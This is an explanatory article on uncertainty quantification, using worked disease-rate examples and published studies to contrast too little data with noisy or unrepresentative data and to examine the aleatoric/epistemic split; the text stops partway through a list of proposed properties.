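# Telling too little data from poor data: epistemic uncertainty, representativeness and effective sample size

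## Three ways a group's data can mislead

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how wrong an estimate or prediction is likely to be. An estimate about a group of people, such as the share who have a disease or the rate at which a diagnostic model misjudges them, can be wrong because there are too few records, because the records contain mistakes, or because the people in the records differ from the people the conclusion is about. Collecting more records of the same kind helps with the first problem but does almost nothing about the other two, so anyone deciding what to do next would want to know which problem lies behind an uncertainty figure. Researchers disagree about whether the problem can be identified from the figure, partly because they use the same words for different things.

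### One group, three data sets

Suppose 30% of a large group of adults have a certain disease. The group is the target population, the people someone wants to draw a conclusion about, and its disease rate is the estimand, the quantity to estimate. Three investigators who don't know this rate each have a set of records with a yes-or-no label for the disease. All three estimate the rate by dividing the number of yes labels by the number of records. A rule like this for turning data into an estimate is called an estimator.

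Data set A has 100 randomly chosen people, all correctly labeled. Data set B has 1,000 randomly chosen people, but a faulty process has flipped one in five of their yes/no labels at random. Data set C has 1,000 correctly labeled people, but people with the disease were half as likely as others to be included, perhaps because the records come from workplaces and many ill people have stopped working.

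On average, the investigator with A gets the correct 30%. In B, out of every 100 people, 24 of the 30 with the disease keep the right label and 14 of the 70 healthy people get a wrong one, so the expected estimate is 38%. In C, cases enter the sample at half the rate of non-cases, which leaves 15 cases for every 70 non-cases, or about 17.6% (15 out of 85).

Each investigator also reports a standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate would vary between data sets of the same kind. For a proportion p in n records, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

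| Data set | Records | Expected reading | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: few, clean, random | 100 | 30% | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| B: many, one label in five flipped | 1,000 | 38% | 1.5 | +8.0 | 8.1 |
| C: many, cases half as likely to appear | 1,000 | 17.6% | 1.2 | −12.4 | 12.4 |

C has the smallest standard error of the three data sets and A by far the largest, but the true errors, in the last column, run in the opposite order. C's standard error is even smaller than the 1.4 points that 1,000 clean random records would give. The missing cases make C's estimate look more precise because they push p further from one half, where the formula gives smaller standard errors.

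An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many data sets of the same kind and the true value. Its variance is the square of its standard error. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is in percentage points. For B, the mean squared error is 64 + 2.4. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the variance would drop from 2.4 to about 0.02, but the squared bias would stay at 64. The investigator would then report a standard error of 0.15 points for an estimate that is still 8 points off.

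The same thing happens in real surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three American surveys with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's had about 75,000 per wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, the Census Bureau's was 14 too high and the Axios-Ipsos panel's was 4.2 too high. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure.

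As a sample grows, its bias persists and makes up a larger share of the mean squared error. In B that share is about 73% with 100 records and 96% with 1,000. Bradley and colleagues wrote that small biases are "compounded" as samples grow. A reader objected on a statistics blog, in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), that biases merely persist. Kuriwaki agreed, and explained that he and his co-authors had also meant that bias makes up a growing share of the error.

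### Wrong labels and missing people

B's defect is label noise, meaning errors in the recorded outcomes. The process is as likely to flip a given yes as a given no, but the errors cancel only when cases and non-cases are equally common. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bias is the chance of a false yes minus the chance of a false no. In B that is 14 points minus 6, or 8 points, because there are more healthy people than ill ones to mislabel. The bias grows as the disease gets rarer, and at a true rate of 10% the same process would produce a recorded rate of 26%.

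Purely random label flips are also a mild case. Gruber and colleagues report an example from occupation coding, where experts assign standard categories to people's descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes chose the same code 57% of the time, while two experts from the same institute did so about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from each institute's own coding habits, which more labels from the same institute would reproduce.

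C's data are unrepresentative. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) calls "representative sample" an overloaded term and finds no generally accepted definition. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that some machine-learning researchers use the term for equal numbers from each group, which is often the opposite of mirroring a population. For C, representativeness means how closely the recorded cases match the target population in whatever bears on the estimand. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares a random sample to a spoonful of well-stirred soup, which gives the flavour however large the pot.

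A sample can match a group on visible characteristics without matching it on the estimand. C could have the same ages, sexes and postcodes as the whole group and still miss half the cases. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar problem in a 60,000-person American survey from the 2024 election. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but before any weighting the sample still under-represented Donald Trump's voters.

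Machine-learning researchers would call C a case of distribution shift, which means that the data come from a different distribution than the one where the conclusion will be used. A model trained on C would apply the 17.6% rate to a group where the rate is 30%. Shift can also occur without selective recording, for example when the records are complete and accurate but date from twenty years ago, when the disease was rarer.

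B has roughly 380 yes labels in 1,000 records. Accurate records from a group with a true rate of 38% would look the same. C looks the same as a representative sample from a group where about one person in six is ill. Neither defect can be detected from the counts alone. Real records contain more than a single yes or no, and researchers disagree about how much the extra detail helps.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

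Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to lack of knowledge, so more or better data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look the word up.

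In the disease example, even an investigator who knew that the rate was exactly 30% could not tell whether the next person is ill, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty about how far A's estimate is from 30% is epistemic, and another 900 clean records would reduce it.

*Aleatoric* comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and *epistemic* from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*It's all in your head*, 2026). The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Duality* (2006), dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Daston, in *The History of Emergences* (2007), sets out Hacking's thesis that the concept has had two senses ever since, frequency and degree of belief. By the 1990s analysts were applying the two words to uncertainty in models, and the distinction became popular in machine learning after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017.

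A and the next patient are easy to classify as aleatoric or epistemic, but B is not. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the data, mostly incorrect or noisy labels, which would make B's problem aleatoric. Gruber and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for the real spread of outcomes among people with the same recorded features and count everything else as epistemic. Under their definition, the 8-point bias is a kind of model uncertainty, and so epistemic. The first view fits the fact that more records like B's will never remove the bias, and the second fits the fact that carefully rechecking the labels would.

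Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" and "systematic" as other names for aleatoric and epistemic, and readers may easily take "systematic" to mean bias. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against equating the two pairs of terms, because statistical and systematic describe where an uncertainty comes from, while aleatoric and epistemic describe what kind it is. For example, group A's 4.6-point error is entirely statistical, but it is epistemic because more data would remove it.

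### What a flawed data set is worth

The effective sample size of a data set is the number of clean, randomly drawn records that would give the same mean squared error, for a stated estimand and estimator. Chooi and Bradley and colleagues define it in essentially this way. A's effective sample size is 100, the same as its actual size. B and C each have 1,000 records, but their effective sample sizes are about 32 and 14.

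Published figures are even more extreme than these. Meng calculated that survey responses from 1% of American voters in 2016, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400, given the bias he measured in a real survey that year. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook vaccine survey's 250,000 weekly responses were worth a random sample of fewer than 10 people in April 2021. In Chooi's election data, the state samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas, but their effective sizes were all between 12 and 22, with Vermont's at 12 and Texas's at 19. All three calculations needed a benchmark, either election results or official vaccination counts. Without one, the bias and the effective sample size are unknown.

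Survey statisticians also use "effective sample size" for an older measure, due to Leslie Kish, which counts only the precision lost through unequal weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's measure leaves out selection bias, so a survey can have an effective sample size of many thousands by his measure and a dozen by the one that includes selection bias.

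The estimator and the estimand matter as much as the data. If the investigator with B knows that the process flipped 20% of the labels, she can subtract 20 points from the observed 38% and divide by 0.6 to recover the true 30%. The corrected estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the same 1,000 records now have an effective sample size of about 320 instead of 32. But she has to learn the 20% figure from a source other than B.

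C would be much more useful for estimating the average age of people without the disease, if only the disease affected who got into C. Its 824 or so non-cases would then be a random sample of all non-cases, and a clean random sample of the whole group would need nearly 1,200 people to include as many. So C is worth 14 records for estimating how common the disease is, but more than its own size for describing people without it. Meng writes that data quality is always quality for a particular study, because it depends on the purpose, the method of analysis and the records the analyst includes. Saying that a data set is "worth 14 records" therefore has no definite meaning unless these are specified.

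### Two questions and four views

The example raises two questions. Can we split an uncertainty estimate into a part due to too little data and a part due to poor data? What does it mean to say that a flawed data set is worth a certain number of good records?

The standard view divides a model's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, which can be computed from a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over the probabilities that the model might predict. Critics reply that these two terms cannot cover everything researchers use them for. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the terms lump together several distinct quantities. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet cannot be removed by any amount of further data of the same kind, though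 a single observation of another kind removes it.

Survey statisticians who follow Meng trace the error of an average to the quantity of data, the variability of the population and the data defect correlation. The last of these is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the records and the value being averaged. Learning theorists ask how many poor records it takes to match one good one when the defect has a known form. In *Density estimation for biased data*, under large-sample theory, 44 records from a source with a known bias are equivalent to 25 from a direct sample.

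## The view that a model's uncertainty can be split in two

Researchers who divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts mostly do so because the two parts call for different actions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the distinction may not matter to someone who must predict immediately, a point Bayesians often press. But many decisions can wait. A doctor can order another test or pass the case to a specialist, and a research team can choose which records to pay for next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data. More data would make the second estimate more certain but would not help with the first, so anyone planning an outdoor event under the 50% forecast has to accept the risk.

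High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to collect more data or defer to a person who knows more. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, there is reason to stop collecting records of the same kind and accept the noise, or to ask a person for a judgement if the case is inherently ambiguous.

All this assumes that the setting stays fixed, which is when the case for the split is strongest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman keep four things constant: the recorded features, the possible outcomes, the family of models and the process that generates the data. They point out that adding a feature can separate two classes that used to overlap. In the disease example, a good blood test could show whether the next person is ill.

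### Splitting the variance

The simplest example is estimating the group's disease rate. Suppose an investigator starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s cases and f non-cases, Bayes' rule gives a posterior distribution over the rate, Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Three cases in 10 records give Beta(4, 8), and 300 in 1,000 give Beta(301, 701). Each posterior is a second-order distribution because it is a distribution over a probability.

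Now take the next person, and let y be 1 if that person is ill and 0 if not. If the investigator knew the rate θ, y would have mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). She knows only the posterior, which has some mean m and some variance V. The law of total variance splits her uncertainty about y as follows:

variance of y = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The average of θ(1 − θ) is the aleatoric part, the spread in outcomes that would remain if she knew the rate. The variance of θ is the epistemic part. The average of θ² is m² + V, so the average of θ(1 − θ) is m − m² − V. Adding the epistemic part, V, gives m(1 − m), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability m.

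For a Beta(a, b) distribution, V equals m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). The epistemic share of the total variance is therefore 1/(a + b + 1), whatever the rate. This share is 7.7% (1/13) after 10 records and 0.1% (1/1003) after 1,000.

| | 3 cases in 10 | 300 cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(4, 8) | Beta(301, 701) |
| Predicted chance that the next person is ill | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Total variance | 0.22222 | 0.21016 |
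| Aleatoric variance | 0.20513 | 0.20995 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.01709 | 0.00021 |
| Epistemic share of variance | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.918 | 0.882 |
| Epistemic share of entropy | 6.2% | 0.08% |

With a uniform prior and n records, a + b + 1 is n + 3, so the epistemic share in this example depends only on the number of records, not on their quality. Data sets B (flipped labels) and C (missing cases) both have an epistemic share of 1/1003, the same as 1,000 clean random records. The aleatoric variance does change, but not usefully, rising from 0.210 to about 0.235 in B and falling to about 0.145 in C.

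A defender of the split can reply that the posterior is only as good as the model behind it, which here assumed accurate labels and random sampling. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count such mistakes as epistemic uncertainty, which they divide into approximation uncertainty, about how close the fitted model is to the best one in its family, and model uncertainty, about whether the family is right. But a posterior over the rates of a single family covers only approximation uncertainty. An investigator who suspects flipped labels would have to include that possibility in the model.

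### Splitting the entropy

Variance suits numbers, but many models predict unordered categories, such as diagnoses or objects in a photograph. For these, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, the probability-weighted average of −log p over the possible outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

The split comes from the definition of mutual information, which is the average drop in entropy of one quantity when someone learns another. Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model. The mutual information between y and θ is the entropy of y minus the average entropy of y once θ is known. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, spell out the assumption that this step needs, which is that the training data add nothing about y to someone who already knows the parameters. Moving one term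 across gives:

entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The mean entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. If two equally plausible parameter settings give a patient a 10% and a 90% chance of illness, their mean prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each setting's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic. If both settings gave 50%, the mean prediction would be the same, but the whole bit would be aleatoric.

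The formula goes back to the problem of choosing which data to label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to pick the case whose label y would be most informative about a model's parameters θ. A natural criterion is the expected drop in the entropy of θ after seeing y. That is hard to compute, because a model may have a huge or even infinite number of parameters, and because the calculation needs a new posterior for every candidate case and every label it might receive. Mutual information is symmetric, so Houlsby and colleagues could instead compute the expected drop in the entropy of y after learning θ, which needs only a single posterior. They call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, because it selects cases on which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions.

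The best theoretical argument for the entropy split is that mutual information equals the amount that one more label is expected to reveal about the parameters, which justifies calling it "epistemic". Total uncertainty does not have this property. Houlsby and colleagues note that methods which choose cases by total uncertainty can behave pathologically, repeatedly choosing points near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where another label adds little information.

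Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested this split on three artificial problems. In one, they drew 750 points in three clumps from a curve whose noise varied from place to place. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between clumps, where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not pick out those gaps. Another problem simulated an agent that jumps back to the start whenever it crosses the far edge of a square. The epistemic term peaked near that edge, although data were scarcest in a different corner, because the jump makes the edge harder to learn. So in a richer model the epistemic term depends on both the number of nearby records and how much remains to be learned from them.

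Depeweg and colleagues then used either the epistemic term or the total to choose the model's training data over 150 rounds. On the jumping-agent problem, the test log-likelihood (a score for predictions, where higher is better) was 1.18 with the epistemic term and 0.57 with the total. On the noisy curve, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92. On the remaining problem, the two did about equally well because epistemic and total uncertainty followed a similar pattern.

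*Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses the criterion to choose which galaxy images to label. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) builds on a version of it to decide which medical-style records are worth the cost of completing when follow-up stopped before the outcome was known.

### Getting a second-order distribution from a neural network

A Beta posterior can be computed by counting, but a neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over them. Practitioners approximate it instead. Variational inference methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior. Another method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. If dropout stays on during prediction, each run on the same input uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers over many runs is used in place of the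 posterior. Deep ensembles similarly train several networks separately and compare their predictions.

The choice of approximation affects the split. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard. Their preferred approximation produced a similar decomposition, but others, including ordinary variational inference, did not. Gillis and colleagues add that a small ensemble introduces sampling error, and cite evidence that this can make the additive split break down.

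Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, showed how to get both parts from one network. For each pixel of a photograph, their network predicts a depth (how far away that point is) and a noise variance. They run it 50 times with dropout. The variance of the 50 predicted depths is the epistemic part, and the average of the 50 noise variances is the aleatoric part. This split again follows the law of total variance.

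The method needs no labels for the noise. In its basic version, the training loss for each pixel is the squared error divided by twice the predicted variance, plus half the logarithm of that variance. A large predicted variance shrinks the penalty for an error but increases the logarithm, so it lowers the loss only where errors are large. Kendall and Gal point out that this also limits the influence of wrong labels. It does so only for errors that look like scatter, because if the labels err consistently in one direction, the network can fit them with a shifted prediction and a small variance.

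They then trained on a quarter, a half and all of a set of 400 images called Make3D, and tested on held-out images from the same set.

| Training images | Typical depth error (RMS) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |

With more training data, the epistemic variance fell by almost two-thirds and the aleatoric variance barely changed, as their definitions imply. When Kendall and Gal tested the network trained on all the data on indoor scenes from another data set, the epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance went from 0.485 to 0.461. This is probably the most persuasive result for the split, since it suggests that epistemic variance tracks the amount of data and gives some warning of unfamiliar inputs.

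The two kinds of uncertainty separated less cleanly in their second experiment, where networks labelled the objects in street scenes. On indoor images the epistemic measure rose about ninefold, but the aleatoric one also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. They also found that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly makes up for the missing one. Both experiments varied how many images the networks saw, not how accurate the labels were, so they test only whether the epistemic estimate tracks the quantity of data. Later benchmarks have tested such estimates harder.

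### Evidential networks and the proof against them

Fifty runs per prediction take a lot of computation, and Kendall and Gal report a fifty-fold slowdown for some architectures. Evidential networks avoid this by producing the second-order distribution in a single run. For a yes-or-no question, such a network outputs the a and b of a Beta distribution. For more than two classes, it outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta. Users can read these parameters as pseudo-counts, as if the network had seen a certain number of relevant cases of each class.

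For the disease rate, the investigator got a and b by counting. A network's training data usually contain any particular input at most once, so the network cannot get these values by counting and has to learn plausible ones. Most evidential methods do this by minimising a loss that compares the predicted distribution with the observed label. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that the losses in use at the time do not recover epistemic uncertainty.

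They set two minimal conditions for a suitable loss. The uncertainty in the best-scoring distribution should shrink, on average, as the number of records grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should converge to the true probability. They then examined the most common kind of loss, which averages an ordinary loss, computed against the label, over probabilities θ drawn from the predicted distribution.

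Squared error gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose the predicted distribution has mean m and variance V. The average of (θ − y)² over the draws is (m − y)² + V, so V adds to the loss whatever the label is and however many records there are. The loss is therefore lowest when V is zero and m is the observed frequency. Minimizing it leads to complete certainty that the rate is 30%, whether the data are 3 cases in 10 or 300 in 1,000. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex loss, including the logarithmic one. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average of the draws is never higher than the average loss over them, so replacing a spread-out distribution with a single point at its mean never makes the score worse.

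To prevent this, developers had already added a penalty, with strength λ, that grows as the distribution moves away from a uniform prior. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the best distribution is still a single point, and if it is too large, the distribution never converges to the truth. Their bounds may leave a range of λ in between that neither result covers, though they argue that tighter proofs would narrow it.

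They also simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best distribution, which ranges from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. After 100 tosses the entropy was 0 with λ at 0.00001, about 6.5 with λ at 0.1 and about 9.7 with λ at 10. For the larger values of λ, the entropy fell as tosses accumulated, as it should, but it depended almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ at 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ at 10 both gave 8.19, so making λ ten times larger had the same effect as discarding nine tosses out of ten. The entropy falls this way when a single penalty applies to the whole data set. Bengs and colleagues describe the published methods as attaching a penalty to every example, in which case the penalty's influence does not fade as the data grow.

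The underlying difficulty is that data contain outcomes but no samples of the second-order distribution. A coin has one bias, so no one can observe a spread of biases and fit a curve to it. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level seems to need a prior, which then influences the resulting estimate of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) extends their result to regression and count data. It compares evidential methods with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions that would come from retraining the model on fresh samples of the same size, and finds that they do not reproduce this spread. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reviews those theorems and explains that one common type of loss has no unique best distribution.

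Bengs and colleagues leave room to defend evidential methods. Their proofs cover only the losses that researchers had proposed by then, so a better loss might exist, and they acknowledge that the methods usually do well in experiments, for reasons that are not fully clear. Researchers who use the methods have tended to accept the proofs but still use the methods. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, accepts that its own loss has the flaw in theory. Following earlier work, it treats the output as a useful stand-in for uncertainty, not an exact measure. In practice, it relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

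This defence is reasonable if the aim is to rank inputs by uncertainty. It doesn't help if the output is read as a number of records, because that number depends on the strength of the penalty and on when training stops, and a person chooses both. The proof does not apply to the Beta posterior, which comes from Bayes' rule and not from minimising one of these losses. It does not directly apply to dropout or ensembles either, although Bengs and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is general.

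### Training a separate part for each component

Dropout and ensembles compute both kinds of uncertainty from the same set of predictions, and in practice the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. If they do, they cannot guide different decisions. Two papers from 2026 address this by giving each kind its own part of the model and its own training signal.

Both use concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes a person can understand and then use them to predict the final label. For restaurant reviews, the attributes might be food quality, service, ambience and noise level. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) builds a system called CREDENCE on top of a frozen language model. Five small modules, deliberately made different from one another, each predict every attribute. The variance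 of their predictions is the epistemic estimate. Their lowest and highest predictions also form an interval, which is a simple case of a credal set. A separate module learns the aleatoric estimate from how often human annotators disagreed about an attribute or could not determine it.

On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked an attribute "unknown", against 0.356 for the best competing method. The epistemic estimate had a much weaker link with prediction errors, at 0.287, against 0.189 for a comparable ensemble. Removing the aleatoric module cut the aleatoric correlation to 0.356 and left the epistemic figure almost unchanged, while going from 3 to 15 modules raised only the epistemic figure. The separation therefore works in that each estimate depends on its own part of the system. But the aleatoric result depends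 heavily on the data set. On comments labelled with emotions, the correlation with annotator disagreement was below 0.2.

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, made the division stricter. One module learns to predict the size of the model's own error on each attribute. Another learns to match the entropy of the annotators' labels, so that if three of five annotators choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", its target is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). The two modules share no trainable parameters and receive different projections of the input. The paper proves that training one therefore has no direct effect on the other. It adds that this does not show that either output measures what its name suggests, which has to be tested by experiment.

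Across five benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods and 0.05 to 0.08 for the separated model. The separated model's correlation is low partly because its training loss penalises correlation directly. Without that penalty, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, still far below the standard methods. A low correlation is weak evidence on its own, since two unrelated random numbers would also have one. Questions with more than one acceptable answer provide better evidence, because the standard methods became much worse at detecting errors as ambiguity rose. For an ensemble, the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one fell from 0.73 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. For the separated model, it fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

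Both papers sort cases by whether the estimate of each kind of uncertainty is low or high, and use this as the basis for what to do with each case.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Proposed action | Accuracy, CREDENCE, restaurant reviews | Accuracy, separated model, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Accept the prediction | 78.8% | 76% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% | 66% |
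| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% | 83% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% | 60% |

On the ambiguous questions, a standard method placed 79% of cases in the two groups where both uncertainties are low or both are high, which left few cases for the other two actions. The separated model spread the cases almost evenly across the four groups. The accuracies are also consistent with the idea that a model can predict well on cases that people find debatable. But they mean that both systems send people the cases where the model is already most accurate. The justification is that people may legitimately disagree about such cases, not that a person would catch more mistakes there.

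Another CREDENCE result doesn't fit well with the definitions, under which aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible. When the researchers replaced uncertain attribute predictions with the true labels, correcting those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy on restaurant reviews by 18.7 points, while correcting those with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised it by 6.4. Mukherjee and his co-authors explain that annotators disagree most about attributes that matter for the final label.

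These models do better than the older methods largely because they have several people's labels for the same case, while most data sets have only one. But if all the annotators share a mistaken habit, they will agree, so the aleatoric module learns a low target. The epistemic module cannot learn about the mistake either, because it learns to predict errors measured against those same labels. Neither module receives any information about people who never entered the data.

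## The view that the two-part split is ill-defined

CREDENCE and the separated model are both built on the assumption that every uncertain case has an aleatoric part and an epistemic part for a module to estimate. Critics raise three objections that are easy to confuse. Some argue that the line between noise and ignorance depends on which features a modeller records and which model she fits. Others accept the line but criticize entropy and mutual information as measures of what lies on each side. A third group complains that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for far more than two quantities. Answering one of these objections often does not answer the others.

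### How one more feature turns noise into ignorance

The objection about features is familiar in structural engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (an older form of "aleatoric") if she sees none. The label therefore depends on whether the modeller thinks she can reduce the uncertainty.

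Suppose that 40% of the people in the disease example carry a blood marker that nobody has recorded. Among carriers 60% are ill, and among everyone else 10%, so the overall rate is still 30%. An investigator who knows only the overall rate assigns the next person's outcome a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, all of it aleatoric. If the investigator also knows whether that person carries the marker, the variance is 0.24 for a carrier and 0.09 for anyone else, or 0.15 on average. The difference of 0.06 was classed as aleatoric because the marker wasn't in the records, but a blood test would remove it.

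The new column also raises the average epistemic variance from 0.00021 to about 0.00033, because the same 1,000 records are now split between two rates, with about 400 for carriers and 600 for the rest. Adding more columns would keep reducing the noise but leave ever smaller groups to estimate from.

*Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates the same shift in seismology. As seismologists' procedures for predicting how strongly the ground will shake become more sophisticated, variability they used to treat as aleatory becomes epistemic. A coin toss is the extreme case, since anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025).

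Some randomness may remain even when every relevant variable is recorded. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* warns that the term "aleatoric" covers both noise that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model and randomness that belongs to a fundamental theory. Radioactive decay is of the second kind, on the usual reading of quantum theory. Noise in medical records is nearly always of the first kind, and there *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) seems right to describe the split as a decision about where to stop refining.

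The choice of model has the same effect as the choice of features. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data, where some error remains no matter how many records are added. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the chosen family cannot remove would count this error as aleatoric, but those who define it as the spread in the outcomes themselves would not, since a curve would remove the error.

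Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, simulated two classes separated by a curved boundary, so that they knew the true probabilities. They trained neural networks of different widths on 20,000 examples. Networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, and more data would not have helped. Wider networks removed the excess uncertainty. They therefore argue that asking whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete without naming the resource that would reduce it, which could be data, computing time or a larger model. In another simulation, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and its uncertainty rose towards the true level as the data grew. So uncertainty need not fall as knowledge improves, even when the data are clean and the model is adequate.

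### The reply that the split is relative

Defenders of the split can accept all of this, because they assume a fixed setting before they divide the uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), for example, grants that measuring extra features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but treats this as reformulating the problem. This reply works well enough as a definition. The disease example has an exact answer in each setting, 0.15 if the records include the marker and 0.21 if they don't.

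But the reply narrows the question to a fixed data-generating process, which in data set B includes the faulty labelling. An investigator choosing between more records and better records wants to know what would happen if that process changed, and an uncertainty figure computed with the process held fixed has no bearing on that.

The usual definitions can also conflict when everything is held fixed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs a noiseless case in which a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the outcome, but no record of the permitted kind carries any information about that fact. The entire bit of uncertainty is epistemic if measured by mutual information, but aleatoric if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that vanishes with more training data. The paper proves that no classification can satisfy both definitions.

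Even so, engineers have a good reason to keep the labels. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose two bridges of the same design each have an estimated 1% chance of failing in a severe storm. If the 1% comes from chance events at each site, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000. If it comes from a 1% chance that the design calculation is wrong, an error would bring down both bridges, so the chance that both fail is 1 in 100.

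### What entropy makes of complete ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, leave the distinction alone and attack the formulas. They list six properties, numbered A0 to A5, that they think measures computed from a second-order distribution ought to have:

- A0: No uncertainty is negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the whole distribution sits on a single probability.
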